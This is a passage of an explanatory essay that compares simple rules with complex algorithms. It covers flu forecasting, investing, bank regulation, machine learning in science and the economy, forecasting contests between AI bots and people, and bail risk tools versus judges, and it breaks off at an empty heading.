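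Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues (2014), in *The Parable of Google Flu*, identified two causes of Google Flu Trends' errors. The first was overfitting. The engineers had searched 50 million terms for those that best fit just 1,152 data points. If a meaningless term has even a 1 in 10,000 chance of matching well, 50 million of them will produce about 5,000 good matches by chance. An early sign of this was that the engineers had to weed out searches about high-school basketball, which is also played in winter. Lazer and colleagues called the resulting model "part flu detector, part winter detector".

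Lazer and colleagues suspected that the second cause of the overestimates was Google's changes to its search engine, which altered the behaviour that its flu model relied on. In 2011 Google began to suggest related searches, and by early 2012 it was showing possible diagnoses to people who typed in symptoms such as "cough". Searches for flu treatments, and for how to tell flu from a cold, rose and fell with the model's errors. The usual explanation for the overestimates was that alarming news stories led healthy people to search for flu, but Lazer and colleagues thought this couldn't account for more than two years of high readings.

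Lazer and colleagues proposed combining sources as a remedy. Over the period they tested, Google Flu Trends was off by 0.486 percentage points on average. A model using only the CDC's older figures and the time of year was off by 0.311, and one using both the CDC's figures and Google's was off by 0.232. The searches did contain useful information about flu, but Google had used it badly.

Katsikopoulos and colleagues, including Gigerenzer, later tested the recency rule on every week for which Google's predictions exist, from March 2007 to August 2015. The rule forecasts each week's figure by repeating the CDC's figure for the week before. Its average error was 0.20 percentage points, against 0.38 for Google Flu Trends. Always predicting that nobody would visit a doctor with flu would have given an error of about 1.8. Using the figure from the same week a year earlier gave an error of 0.73,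 since flu often varies greatly from year to year.

Simplicity may not be why the recency rule beat Google. A regression with two weights, updated every week, did about as well as the rule. The CDC also revises its figures after publishing them, and the main test used the final versions. When Katsikopoulos and colleagues repeated the test with the figures available to forecasters at the time, the errors were 0.27 for the recency rule, 0.24 for the regression and 0.42 for Google. The rule also needs a health agency that counts flu cases every week, while Google was trying to be faster than that agency. Google kept its formula secret, so the researchers couldn't separate the reasons it did worse.

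### Simple or adaptable?

In *Commentary on “Transparent modelling of influenza incidence”* (2021), the economist Jennifer Castle argues that the recency rule predicts flu better because it adapts quickly, and that its simplicity is incidental. A model that always predicts the same constant is one of the simplest possible, but it would be useless for flu.

Her argument can be put into numbers. Suppose a series of readings scatters randomly around a steady level with variance σ². A forecaster who always predicts the long-run average will have an expected squared error of about σ². One who follows the recency rule and predicts the latest reading will have twice that, 2σ², because the forecast carries over the randomness in that reading. Now suppose the level jumps by an amount d. The long-run average is then off by d every week until someone notices, and its expected squared error rises to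 σ² + d². The recency rule misses the jump once and then goes back to 2σ². After that, it does better whenever d is larger than σ.

The recency rule's ability to recover doesn't depend on having few weights to estimate, and a complex model could have the same ability. Castle suggests building it into models that use big data. She also points out that when an epidemic is growing exponentially, the recency rule's forecasts will be too low every week. In their *Reply to commentaries on “Transparent modelling of influenza incidence”*, Katsikopoulos and colleagues added a "trend-recency" rule, which carries the latest change forward.

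Castle also doesn't accept that big models must overfit. If a computer screens 10,000 irrelevant variables with a test that each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of passing by luck, it keeps one on average. However, a test this strict also throws out variables with real but weak effects.

The wider record on forecasting is mixed. A 2015 review by Kesten Green and J. Scott Armstrong covered 97 comparisons between simple and complex methods and found that complexity raised the error by 27% on average. But a highly complex method won M4, a large forecasting competition held in 2018.

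### Investments and banks

Simple rules should do well in finance, because returns are noisy and markets change. In 1952 Harry Markowitz worked out how to choose the investments that give the highest expected return for a given level of risk, which later won him a Nobel prize. His method needs estimates of each asset's average return and variance, and of how each pair of assets moves together. That means 350 estimates for 25 assets and 1,325 for 50. The simple alternative, known as 1/N, splits the money equally among the assets and needs no estimates.

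*Optimal Versus Naive Diversification* (DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal, 2009) compared 14 versions of the optimising approach with the equal split on seven sets of market data. None was consistently better on later data, on measures including the Sharpe ratio, which is the return above a safe investment's divided by how much the return fluctuates. From simulations based on the US stock market, DeMiguel and colleagues estimated that Markowitz's method would need about 3,000 months (250 years) of data to beat the equal split with 25 assets, and about 6,000 months (500 years) with 50. The market would have changed greatly by then.

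Gigerenzer often tells this story, and adds that Markowitz himself used the equal split for his retirement money. The economist Jason Collins used to tell it too, until he read the later papers. His article *The 1/N portfolio versus the optimal strategy* describes a 2010 reply by Mark Kritzman and colleagues, who objected that DeMiguel's team had estimated future returns from the previous five or ten years alone. In February 2009, just after the crash, investors using this method would have expected stocks to lose 5.66% and bonds to earn about 3%. Nobody who believed that would hold stocks. Kritzman's team found that the optimised portfolios beat the equal split when they used longer histories, or even made-up but plausible expectations.

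Other researchers replied that many such wins come from trying lots of methods on the same old data and publishing the ones that worked. Collins concludes that neither side has settled the matter. He has stopped citing the 500 years, though he still suspects that the equal split is sound. He also notes that anyone using the rule has to choose N. An investor with three stocks and two bonds could divide the money into five parts or into two, with quite different risks.

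Haldane and Madouros were mainly concerned with bank regulation. The first international agreement on bank capital, Basel I in 1988, was 30 pages long. It sorted assets into five risk classes, and a regulator could check a bank's capital with pen and paper. Basel II, agreed in 2004, shortly before the financial crisis, was 347 pages long and encouraged banks to use their own risk models.

Haldane and Madouros then tested which measures would have predicted bank failures. According to the Bank of England's (2012) summary of their speech, simple measures did better than complex ones. The leverage ratio, which compares a bank's capital with its total assets and ignores how risky they are, beat the risk-weighted measures, as did measures based on a bank's market value. Models that combined many indicators did worse than the simple measures. The later three-question tree, tested on the banks that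 failed in 2008, was competitive with a logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes.

Simple rules suit bank crises partly because crises are rare, which leaves few failures to learn from, and because the losses are occasionally enormous. Banks also react to the rules, and Haldane and Madouros say that complex rules lead people to manage to the small print. But by their own account, banks also found ways around the simpler Basel I during the 1990s, because its categories were so blunt. The evidence for the tree also comes from a single crisis, and the next one may start with problems that its three questions don't cover.

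### What very large networks change

The most serious challenge to Gigerenzer's argument is that neural networks with more weights than training examples can predict new cases well, although by the usual reasoning they should overfit badly. A network's error on new cases often rises as it approaches the size where it can just fit its training data perfectly, then falls as it grows further. A very large network can fit the same examples in many ways, and ordinary training tends to find a smooth one.

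The split into bias and variance still holds for these networks, but counting weights is not a reliable way to judge their variance. In 2025 Marina Dubova and colleagues, including Gigerenzer, reviewed this research in a paper on parsimony, the preference for simple models. They concluded that complex models are sometimes essential to scientific progress and that simple and complex models can complement each other.

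None of this helps if conditions change. Gigerenzer's 2022 book, published before ChatGPT's release, anticipated the objection that newer algorithms are far bigger and better. He answered that the stable-world principle covers every algorithm that uses the past to predict a future nobody can determine. He has kept to this view. The notes to a later interview, El Podcast's *Why AI Still Loses to Humans*, quote him as saying that "AI works well where tomorrow is like yesterday" and falters under uncertainty. He considers AI well suited to tasks such as chess and translation, thinks that language models work by correlation without understanding, and expects driverless cars to stay confined to certain areas.

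A weakness of the principle is that it gives no way to measure stability in advance. Gigerenzer's group can state exact conditions for take-the-best and check them in a data set, but there is no such test for "stable" and "uncertain", so it is tempting to call a field stable once a machine has mastered it. Conversation has no fixed list of possible states, so on Gigerenzer's definitions it looks closer to uncertain than stable, yet language models do it well. Contests in forecasting news events, covered in the next section, are a fairer test because few people would call the news stable.

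The definitions also allow for a model trained on data from many different settings. A network trained on one hospital's records may fail at the next hospital, but one trained on records from hundreds of hospitals may have learned what tends to vary between them. Gigerenzer asks researchers to test models on a different population from the one that supplied the data, which would show whether this broader training works in a given case.

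### Rules for ordinary records

Courts, lenders and welfare offices mostly work with tables, in which each row is a person and each column a fact such as age or number of previous arrests. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that high-stakes decisions based on such records don't need opaque models, because when the columns are meaningful, a rule people can read is usually about as accurate as one they can't. Unlike Gigerenzer, she is willing to use a great deal of computing power to find the best simple rule. Explaining an opaque model afterwards is a poor substitute for a readable rule, because the explanation only approximates what the model does. A readable rule also lets a defendant notice that someone typed in the wrong number of arrests.

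Jongbin Jung, Sharad Goel and colleagues proposed a way to build such rules. They pick a handful of facts, run a regression on them, and round the weights to small whole numbers so that a person can add up the score in their head. On 22 data sets from different fields, these scores performed about as well as much more complex machine-learning models, which agrees with what Dawes found about weights.

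More recent benchmarks are less favourable to simple rules. In January 2025 Noah Hollmann and colleagues published a paper in *Nature* on TabPFN, a neural network trained on millions of artificial tables before it is used on real ones. On tables of up to 10,000 rows, it beat carefully tuned versions of the best existing methods. Simple rules were supposed to be safest on small tables like these. TabPFN avoids the problem in the exam example because it applies what it learned in training about what patterns in tables usually look like.

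A complex model that beats a simple rule on average across many datasets may still gain very little on the one that matters to a court. Benchmarks also usually test models on cases held out at random from the same dataset, so the test cases arose under the same conditions as the training cases. The complex model's lead may not last after a change in the law or a recession.

A good simple rule is often likely to exist, because many different models can fit the same data almost equally well. Researchers call this collection of models the Rashomon set, and a large set is likely to include a simple model. Manchanda and colleagues, including Rudin, used Rashomon sets to study Texas bail magistrates. They found 1,188 small decision trees that matched one magistrate's rulings nearly as well as the best tree did.

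About 18% of the rulings fitted none of the trees for the magistrate who made them. The team read the paperwork for 100 of these rulings and found an ordinary explanation for every one. Some were mistakes on the form. In others the magistrate knew something missing from the database, such as a pending case in another county or how violent an assault had been. These latter cases resemble Meehl's broken legs, but the study compared the trees only with rulings and had no data on what the defendants did next, so it didn't check whether the magistrates were right to act on what they knew.

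Age mattered for all 21 magistrates in the rulings that the trees fit, but the trees for one pair of magistrates gave different results for 94% of defendants aged 24 or under.

Nearly all the comparisons in this literature are between two procedures that a computer runs, so a win for the simple one doesn't show that people do well when they use simple rules in their heads. An article in Behavioral Scientist on simple heuristics argues that the same rule usually works better when a machine applies it. It makes an exception for unstable environments, where few researchers have compared people with machines. There a person might notice that the old rule has stopped working and switch to another, which the recency rule, though quick, can't do.

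## What has machine learning delivered in science and the economy?

The claim that machine learning has driven recent gains in science and business is easiest to test in fields where people can later check whether a prediction was right, such as protein structure, weather forecasting and mathematics. The economic evidence is harder to interpret.

### Proteins, weather and proofs

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Working out one shape in a laboratory can take months or years. AlphaFold 2, a neural network from Google DeepMind, predicts the shape from the amino acid sequence. It also uses the sequences of related proteins in other species, because two positions in the chain that tend to mutate together often touch in the folded protein. DeepMind trained it on a public archive of laboratory-determined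 shapes that biologists had been building since the 1970s.

In CASP, a contest held every two years, entrants predict the structures of proteins from their sequences. Nobody has published the structures yet, so no entrant can have trained on the answers. John Jumper and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2021 that AlphaFold 2 had placed protein backbones with a median error of 0.96 ångströms in the 2020 contest, less than the width of a carbon atom (about 1.4 ångströms). The next best method had an error of 2.8 ångströms. AlphaFold 2 was less accurate for proteins with few known relatives.

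Better predictions of protein structure have not yet transformed medicine. Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, writes that AI has sped up drug discovery far less than it has sped up mathematics. Researchers still have to make a protein and test it in a living system to check a prediction about its function.

Physics-based weather forecasts were already very good before machine learning. A physics model divides the atmosphere into boxes and uses the laws of motion and heat to calculate how each box will change over small time steps. A learned model makes its forecasts without those equations. *AIFS ENS becomes operational* (Lang and Magnusson, 2025) explains that it is trained on past records to predict the atmosphere's state on one date from its state on the date before.

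The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) now runs learned and physics-based models side by side. It put its learned model, AIFS, into daily operation in February 2025. AIFS beat the physics models by up to 20% on many measures, including the tracks of tropical cyclones, and used about a thousandth of the energy per forecast (ECMWF, 2025). In July the centre added a set of 51 slightly different learned forecasts that together show the range of likely weather. It again reported gains of up to 20%, though at a lower resolution than the physics version (ECMWF, 2025). Both figures are maximums, so the typical gain is smaller.

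A later issue of the ECMWF newsletter describes the learned forecasts as better on many measures and less likely to change sharply from one run to the next, but reports a small fall in skill over the previous 12 months. The fall could be an early sign of distribution shift, or the year's weather may have been harder to predict. Learned models also still depend on physics, because they train mostly on a reconstruction of past weather that the centre makes by combining observations with its physics model. On 4 December 2026 the centre announced *AIFS-SUBS* (2026), an experimental learned model that forecasts up to six weeks ahead.

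Progress in mathematics came more suddenly. Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* reported in June 2026 that the best model had got six or seven of ten research-level problems basically right. By September, according to Hall, AI had solved a few open problems, and some of the AI companies' proofs had led to accusations that the companies were scooping academics. There is no human error rate to compare with AI's on open problems, because these are by definition problems that unaided mathematicians had not solved.

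### Where the bottleneck went

In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 working scientists in the United States and Britain. On average, the scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, most of which they put back into research. But about 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages such as experiments and data collection. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. Codreanu told Hall that, of those who saved time, 89% spent more than a tenth of it checking the AI's output and 46% spent more than a quarter.

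Most of the survey's authors work for Google, which sells AI, and they found the scientists through online panels, where heavy users of AI may be over-represented. The hours are the scientists' own estimates, and people can be badly wrong about how much time AI saves them. In a 2025 trial, the research group METR randomly decided whether 16 experienced programmers could use AI on each of 246 tasks. The programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but they took 19% longer with it. Coding tools have improved enormously since then, so the 19% is out of date, but the trial is still a good reason to measure hours instead of relying on estimates.

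The tasks scientists use AI for also limit how much it can speed them up. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed over half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. Reading and writing made up more than half of the average scientist's use. Doing these tasks faster helps, but it doesn't reduce the time needed to run an experiment on mice.

### Building AI and using it

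AI can raise a country's output in two ways. Companies spend money building it, and other companies may produce more by using it. Only the second is evidence of whether the technology works, because a data centre adds to construction spending even if nobody finds a good use for it.

Spending on machine learning is enormous, but less of it stays in the United States than headlines suggest. The Harvard economist Jason Furman calculated that investment in information-processing equipment and software made up 4% of American GDP in the first half of 2025 but 92% of its growth (Fortune, 2025). He added that growth would not have been near zero without the boom, because interest rates and electricity prices would probably have been lower and other sectors would have grown more.

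A year later, Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, used the Federal Reserve's main economic model to estimate what would have happened without the boom. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centres and their equipment exceeded its earlier trend by 1.3% of GDP. He assumed that 75% of this extra spending went on imports, which add nothing to American GDP. He therefore estimated that the buildout raised GDP by only about 0.3%, or about 0.6% including the accompanying stock market boom. Furman notes that these estimates come from a single model.

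His estimate leaves out any gain from using AI. He thinks there are signs of one but calls them "debatable and not large". Most other recent studies of the whole economy also find that the gain is small. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve staff paper, concludes that AI has had little effect on overall productivity so far. It attributes the recent pickup in productivity mostly to causes that predate generative AI, and finds that most firms use AI lightly or not at all.

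The disagreement is partly about which measure to use. Labour productivity is output per hour worked, and it rises when workers get more equipment. Total factor productivity is the part of growth that extra hours and equipment don't explain, so economists often use it to look for improvements in technology. *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, puts labour productivity growth at about 2.5% in the year to early 2026, and total factor productivity growth at 0.07% after an adjustment for how hard firms were working their staff and machines. Total factor productivity may miss part of AI's contribution, because it leaves out gains that come from buying more computers.

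Erik Brynjolfsson, who co-wrote the 2012 *Big Data* article, is the best-known optimist. *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (Ma, 2026) reports his view that productivity growth doubled in 2025 as companies began to benefit from years of investment. *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*, an Economist article in The Nightly, puts growth that year at about 1.9%, just under the long-run average.

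The optimists' main argument is the "J-curve". Firms first spend time and money learning to use a new technology, which lowers their measured productivity, and the gains come later. Furman accepts a version of this. He told 冯 (2026), in *AI真的提高了生产力了吗* ("Has AI really raised productivity?"), that perhaps 10% of firms were already gaining a lot, and guessed that AI had added about half a percentage point in total since 2019. The economist Ilian Mihov told the same reporter that he saw no AI miracle in the data. The J-curve may be right, but it predicts weak figures now and strong ones later, so weak figures can't count against it until someone specifies when the gains should appear.

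Gains in particular jobs are easier to find. In a study published in 2025, Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond followed 5,172 customer-support agents as their company introduced an AI assistant. The agents resolved 15% more problems per hour on average, and the least experienced gained most. But such gains may not reach customers. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026), a daily digest of AI news, describes a study of AI coding agents in which programmers produced more code but no more finished software, because people still had to review it all.

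### Forecasting the news

World events are harder for machine learning to predict than protein structures or the weather, because the processes behind them keep changing. The forecasting site Metaculus runs contests with questions such as how many cars Tesla will deliver in a quarter, or whether OpenAI will file for a stock market listing by a certain date. Entrants give probabilities, and Metaculus scores these forecasts once the answer is known.

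The log score, like the Brier score, rewards honest probabilities. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* defines it as ln(p), the natural logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to what actually happened. It is 0 for certainty in the right answer and falls without limit as p approaches zero. If the question is whether a fair die will show a six, a forecaster who gives the true chance, 17%, averages −0.45 over many rolls. One who says 5% averages −0.54, and one who says 30% averages −0.50. The score penalises overconfidence heavily, since moving from 99% to 99.9% gains 0.009 if the forecaster is right and loses 2.3 if not.

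To compare two teams on a yes-or-no question, Metaculus takes the difference between their log scores and multiplies it by 100:

100 × (ln p_bots − ln p_professionals)

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the average score for a team of AI forecasting programs, or bots, in each contest against the site's professional forecasters. A negative score means that the professionals did better. In the two most recent contests, each side had ten members.

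| Contest | Bot team's average score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The bots would score −20 if they gave 65% to an event that happened and the professionals gave it 80%. They would score −0.26 if they gave it 79.8%. The summer gap is far too small to distinguish from luck, but the contests are too short to show that the teams are equal. In spring the teams shared only 99 questions, and Metaculus calculated that the true gap could have been anywhere from about 5 points in the professionals' favour to about 2 in the bots'.

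The best individual people were still ahead in summer, when four of the ten professionals beat every bot. On 20 August, a bot led the summer 2026 Metaculus Cup, which was open to people and machines, a person was second, and AI systems held five of the top ten places, according to de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*. He had written a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters, but he now thinks they are close, though he works with a company that builds such systems.

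ForecastBench, a separate test, has produced a similar result and more dispute. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the test, compared AI with "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record in earlier contests, in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected. Its *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* argues that the human scores come from a single round in 2024, and that many questions are about weather, sport and finance, where easy access to data helps a machine. Its *Not So Fast* adds that clients bring the company new kinds of problem with sparse data.

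Some test questions also come with a betting market's current price, which a forecaster can copy. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) checked 527 forecasters and found none that clearly beat the price they were shown. This counts against the AI systems, but the superforecasters' combined forecast didn't clearly beat the price either.

A broad version of the stable-world principle, in which people keep a clear advantage wherever the future is uncertain, no longer fits the evidence. If complex algorithms did well only where the future resembles the past, bots should still be far behind people at forecasting the news, as they were in mid-2025.

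A narrower version of Gigerenzer's argument still holds. He uses "uncertainty" for situations in which nobody can list everything that might happen, whereas a contest question has a deadline and a fixed set of possible answers. Somebody has already done the hard work of turning a confusing situation into a question. Most questions also resolve within a few months, during which little usually changes. Metaculus's standard instructions for its own bots include a reminder that good forecasters lean towards the status quo because the world usually changes slowly. This is close to the recency rule, so some of these very complex systems may be doing well partly by using a simple heuristic. The contests compare bots with skilled people but not with simple rules, so they don't measure how much the complexity adds.

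### What the successes share

AlphaFold and the weather models had plenty of data, answers that people could check, quick feedback, and errors that did little harm during development. Mathematics has the same advantages, except that its hardest problems lack a large stock of solved examples. Decisions about people usually lack at least one of these advantages.

Courts and lenders often have plenty of records, but because of selective labels, they lack outcomes for everyone they jailed or refused. The protein archive, by contrast, gives the shape of every protein in it. The recorded outcomes may also differ slightly from what users want to predict. A court wants to know whether a defendant will commit a crime, but its records show arrests, which depend partly on where the police patrol. Arrest is a proxy target, a measurable quantity that a system predicts in place of the one its users care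 about. Medical scans are closer to the protein case, since a biopsy can often show what was really there.

Feedback is also slow. A ten-day weather forecast can be checked after ten days, but Ohlin had to wait a year to see how each group of Illinois parolees had done, and a borrower can default on a mortgage much later than that. By then the economy or the law may have changed. People can also change their behaviour in response to a prediction, as banks did when regulators set rules for them, whereas a forecast doesn't affect the weather.

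The consequences of errors may matter most. A system that searches for proofs can fail thousands of times and waste only computing time. Mathematicians keep the attempt that passes the check, so the system is judged by its best attempt. A bail algorithm gets one attempt at each defendant, nobody can check its answer first, and a wrong answer can mean weeks in jail for someone who would have caused no trouble.

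## Do algorithms judge bail and sentencing risk better than judges?

Researchers have studied algorithms more closely for bail decisions than for any other court decisions, because bail depends mainly on a prediction. After an arrest, an American judge decides whether to release the defendant until trial, set bail or, in some cases, order detention. Bail is money the defendant has to put up, and many who can't pay stay in jail. New York law ties the decision to whether the defendant will return to court. Sentencing is harder to study because judges also consider punishment and deterrence, which a risk score doesn't measure.

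The best-known evidence for algorithms comes from simulations of New York bail decisions, and the best-known evidence against them from an experiment in a Wisconsin court. Large gaps in court records complicated both the simulations and the experiment.

### The missing outcomes

Researchers know outcomes only for the defendants whom judges released, a problem called selective labels. Judges choose whom to jail partly on things that nobody writes down, so released defendants may differ from jailed ones even when their records look the same.

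Suppose a tool puts 200 defendants in its riskiest category. At the hearing, 100 of them have a relative there to vouch for them, but the database doesn't record this. If the judge released everyone, 20 of the defendants with relatives present and 60 of the others would miss a court date, so the true rate for the category is 40%. The judge releases the defendants with relatives present and jails the others.

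| | Defendants | Judge's decision | Would miss court if released | Misses on record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative present | 100 | Release | 20 | 20 |
| No relative present | 100 | Jail | 60 | Unknown |

A researcher working from the records sees that 20 of the 100 released defendants missed court. A tool that correctly predicted a 40% risk for the whole category would therefore seem to exaggerate the risk twofold. If the researcher assumes that the 100 jailed defendants would have behaved like released ones with the same record, the judge would seem to have jailed 80 people who would have come back, when the true number is 40. A tool trained on these records would also learn that the category has a 20% risk. A court that relied on it to release all 200 defendants would expect 40 misses and get 80.

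The researcher's assumption would have been correct if the judge had jailed people at random or according to mood. Filling in the missing outcomes is therefore safe only if judges' unrecorded information has no predictive value, which is part of what the comparison was supposed to establish.

Judges may also have aims beyond preventing the outcome the tool predicts. A judge might release a risky defendant because she has small children, or jail a reliable one who has threatened a witness. Both decisions look like mistakes if they are scored on court attendance alone. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi discuss this as the "omitted payoff" problem. It is smaller for bail than for sentencing, because the law allows bail judges fewer aims.

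### Using lenient and strict judges

In New York City, a defendant's judge depends largely on who is sitting in that courtroom on that shift. Rambachan and Ludwig (2024), in *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*, compared judges working in the same courtroom, on the same shift and weekday, in the same month, and confirmed that assignment was as good as random. Since some judges release far more people than others, the comparison works like an experiment.

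Here is an invented example. Two judges each get 1,000 defendants by lot. The lenient judge releases 900 and the strict one releases 700.

| Who decides | Released | Jailed | Released defendants who miss court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient judge | 900 | 100 | 180 |
| Strict judge | 700 | 300 | 119 |
| Lenient judge, then an algorithm jails 200 more | 700 | 300 | 95 |

The two judges' defendants differ only by chance. To test the algorithm, a researcher takes the 900 people the lenient judge released, whose outcomes are all on record. The algorithm ranks them by risk, and the researcher removes the riskiest 200, leaving 700, as many as the strict judge released. If 95 of those 700 missed court, that is a fifth fewer than among the people the strict judge released, with the same number of people jailed. Because the test uses only recorded outcomes, the researcher doesn't have to guess what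 any jailed person would have done.

This works only for rules that jail more people than the lenient judge did. To tell whether an algorithm could safely release more people than any judge does, researchers have to make assumptions about the 100 people even the lenient judge jailed.

Random assignment still limits how wrong those assumptions can be. If every defendant had been released, between 180 and 280 of each judge's thousand would have missed court, depending on how many of the 100 people jailed by the lenient judge would have done so. The strict judge's released defendants account for 119 of these, so between 61 and 161 of the 300 people the strict judge jailed would have missed court, or between 20% and 54%.

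### The New York simulations

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, applied this reasoning to arrests in New York City between 2008 and 2013, about 758,000 of which led to a bail decision. They used gradient-boosted trees to predict from the record whether a defendant would miss court. This method builds many small decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of those before it. For people whom even the most lenient judges had jailed, they tried a range of assumptions about how often those people would have missed court if released.

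In one simulation, following the algorithm reduced crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people. In another, it reduced jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. "Crime" here mostly means failing to appear in court, though every category the team examined fell, including violent crime. Racial disparities could shrink at the same time. These are the largest gains the team found, and they were calculated as if the algorithm's choices took effect in every case.

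The study also found that judges released defendants with a 75% predicted risk at nearly the same rate as those with a 48% risk. Stricter judges chose the extra defendants they jailed from across the whole range of risk, rather than starting with the riskiest and working down.

Judges tended to release high-risk people whose current charge was minor, and to treat low-risk people as dangerous if the charge was serious. Older research also suggests that judges use few of the facts in front of them. In a 2001 experiment by Mandeep Dhami and Peter Ayton, a rule using only two factors best described the bail decisions of about three quarters of the participants. The small decision trees that Manchanda and colleagues fitted to Texas magistrates' decisions suggest the same.

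Kleinberg's team then trained a second model to predict the judges' decisions instead of the defendants' behaviour. Jailing people according to this model reduced crime more than the judges' actual decisions did. Goldberg's models of clinical psychologists had outperformed the psychologists in the same way.

A sceptic can still say that the judges had aims the team didn't know about. The economist Ashesh Rambachan designed a test that allows for this possibility. His paper *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (2024) sets out when researchers can tell a mistaken prediction from an unusual preference.

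Suppose a judge releases some defendants from the riskiest tenth, and 45% of them miss court. The same judge jails some defendants from the safest tenth, of whom at most 25% would have missed court, according to the kind of limit calculated above. Anyone willing to accept a 45% risk should also accept a 25% risk, so no single standard justifies both choices. The judge's private information can't justify them either, because the judge had already used it to choose these people, and the two rates reflect the results of those choices.

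A judge's apparent mistakes could reflect different standards for different groups, such as deliberate leniency toward the young. Rambachan and Ludwig therefore compared defendants only within groups that a judge might reasonably treat differently, such as those defined by race and age, and repeated the test with several such groupings.

They applied the test to the 25 judges who heard the most cases in the same New York data. At least 20% of them made systematic mistakes, or 32% when defendants were grouped by race and by whether the charge was a felony. The figure was around half before the researchers corrected for the possibility that some judges would fail by chance. When the outcome included rearrest as well as missing court, at least 64% failed. All the worst inconsistencies concerned the riskiest fifth or the safest fifth of defendants, most of them Black, and every judge passed in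 the middle of the range. The judges who failed treated very safe and very risky people too much alike.

The 20% figure is a cautious minimum because the test catches only choices that no private information could justify. It also depends on guessing correctly which facts judges may care about for their own sake. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, Rambachan found that a statistical rule did better than the judges who made systematic mistakes, but the results of replacing every judge depended on how one weighs needless detention against missed court dates. New York rewrote its bail law in 2019, so today's judges may make different mistakes.

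### The scores courts actually use

Few courts use anything like Kleinberg's algorithm. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found only one machine-learning tool in use in the field, a system of many decision trees used by Pennsylvania's parole board. The other tools are mostly points-based scores and regressions. Machine learning has a mixed record in this area even in simulations, possibly because court records contain only a few facts, such as age and past offences, which leaves little for a complex model to learn.

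The tools in use rank people by risk moderately well. A 2021 review of six pretrial tools found AUCs between 0.64 and 0.73, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A 2022 review of nine sentencing tools found a wider range, from 0.42 (worse than guessing) to 0.82. Among studies with more than 500 people, the range was 0.57 to 0.75. Few studies reported calibration, so there is little evidence on whether the predicted outcome occurs for about 20% of people rated at 20% risk.

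The best-known tool is COMPAS, a commercial score from Equivant, formerly Northpointe. In 2018 Julia Dressel and Hany Farid recruited people online, gave them short descriptions of real defendants, and asked them to predict who would reoffend. The participants and COMPAS were each right roughly two thirds of the time. Gigerenzer cites this result to argue against complex secret formulas, pointing out that COMPAS uses more than 130 variables and that courts have consulted it on more than a million defendants.

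Dyevre and Shahvaroughi think the experiment's design inflated the volunteers' accuracy. After each case, the volunteers learned whether they had been right, so they could quickly pick up how common reoffending was and which facts went with it. In 2020 Zhiyuan Lin, Sharad Goel and others published a reply in which people who got no such feedback did considerably worse. A bail judge may wait months to learn what a released defendant did, and never learns what a jailed one would have done.

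The volunteers also saw a few relevant facts, in the same format each time. Goel and colleagues argued in 2021 that this makes people perform better than they would in court, where judges have to read police reports, victims' statements and unstructured assessments. So the experiment doesn't show that judges can match COMPAS. It is better evidence that most of COMPAS's variables add little, since the volunteers did as well as the full score with only a few facts.

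### A trial in a Wisconsin court

These comparisons of tools with people don't show whether judges decide better when they have a tool. The first randomised trial of that question in a real court tested the Public Safety Assessment in Dane County, Wisconsin. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) analysed 1,891 first arrests from the trial. In a randomly chosen half of cases, the judge received the Assessment's scores and a recommendation of either cash bail or a "signature bond", meaning release without payment. In the other half, the judge decided without them.

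The design partly gets round the selective labels problem. An unnecessary bail decision, or false positive, imposes cash bail on someone who would have stayed out of trouble if released. Nobody can count these decisions directly. But because the court assigned the advice at random, the cases with and without it should contain the same share of people who would stay out of trouble. If the advice leads the judge to release 20 more of these people per thousand cases, it must have prevented 20 unnecessary bail decisions per thousand. The researchers can therefore measure the change in these errors without knowing the total.

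The advice made no significant difference to the judge's error rate, either for men and women or for white and non-white defendants. The judge went against the recommendation in just over 30% of cases. Seeing it raised agreement by only 5.6 percentage points, or about one case in 18, so it couldn't have improved many decisions. A trial of this size could also miss a real gain of two or three points.

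The researchers then worked out how the Assessment would have done alone. It was harsher than the judge and produced substantially more false positives (unnecessary bail decisions), but the team found no significant reduction in false negatives (releases of people whom the police then rearrested). The judge was the better choice if a false positive is at least 1.78 times as bad as a false negative. The data didn't favour the Assessment alone at any ratio the team tried, from one hundredth to one hundred. Llama 3, a 2024 language model given the same facts, was also too harsh, though much stronger models now exist.

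These results are compatible with Kleinberg's. Kleinberg's team trained a flexible model on hundreds of thousands of local cases, whereas the Assessment adds up nine facts and can be adopted by any court. Its recommendation also depends on a separate table, in which officials decide which scores call for cash bail. If they set the threshold too low, the Assessment would recommend cash bail needlessly even if its scores ranked people well. Ben-Michael and colleagues call their results interim because they cover only about 40% of the cases in the trial, and the evidence comes from one county.

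### When judges depart from the advice

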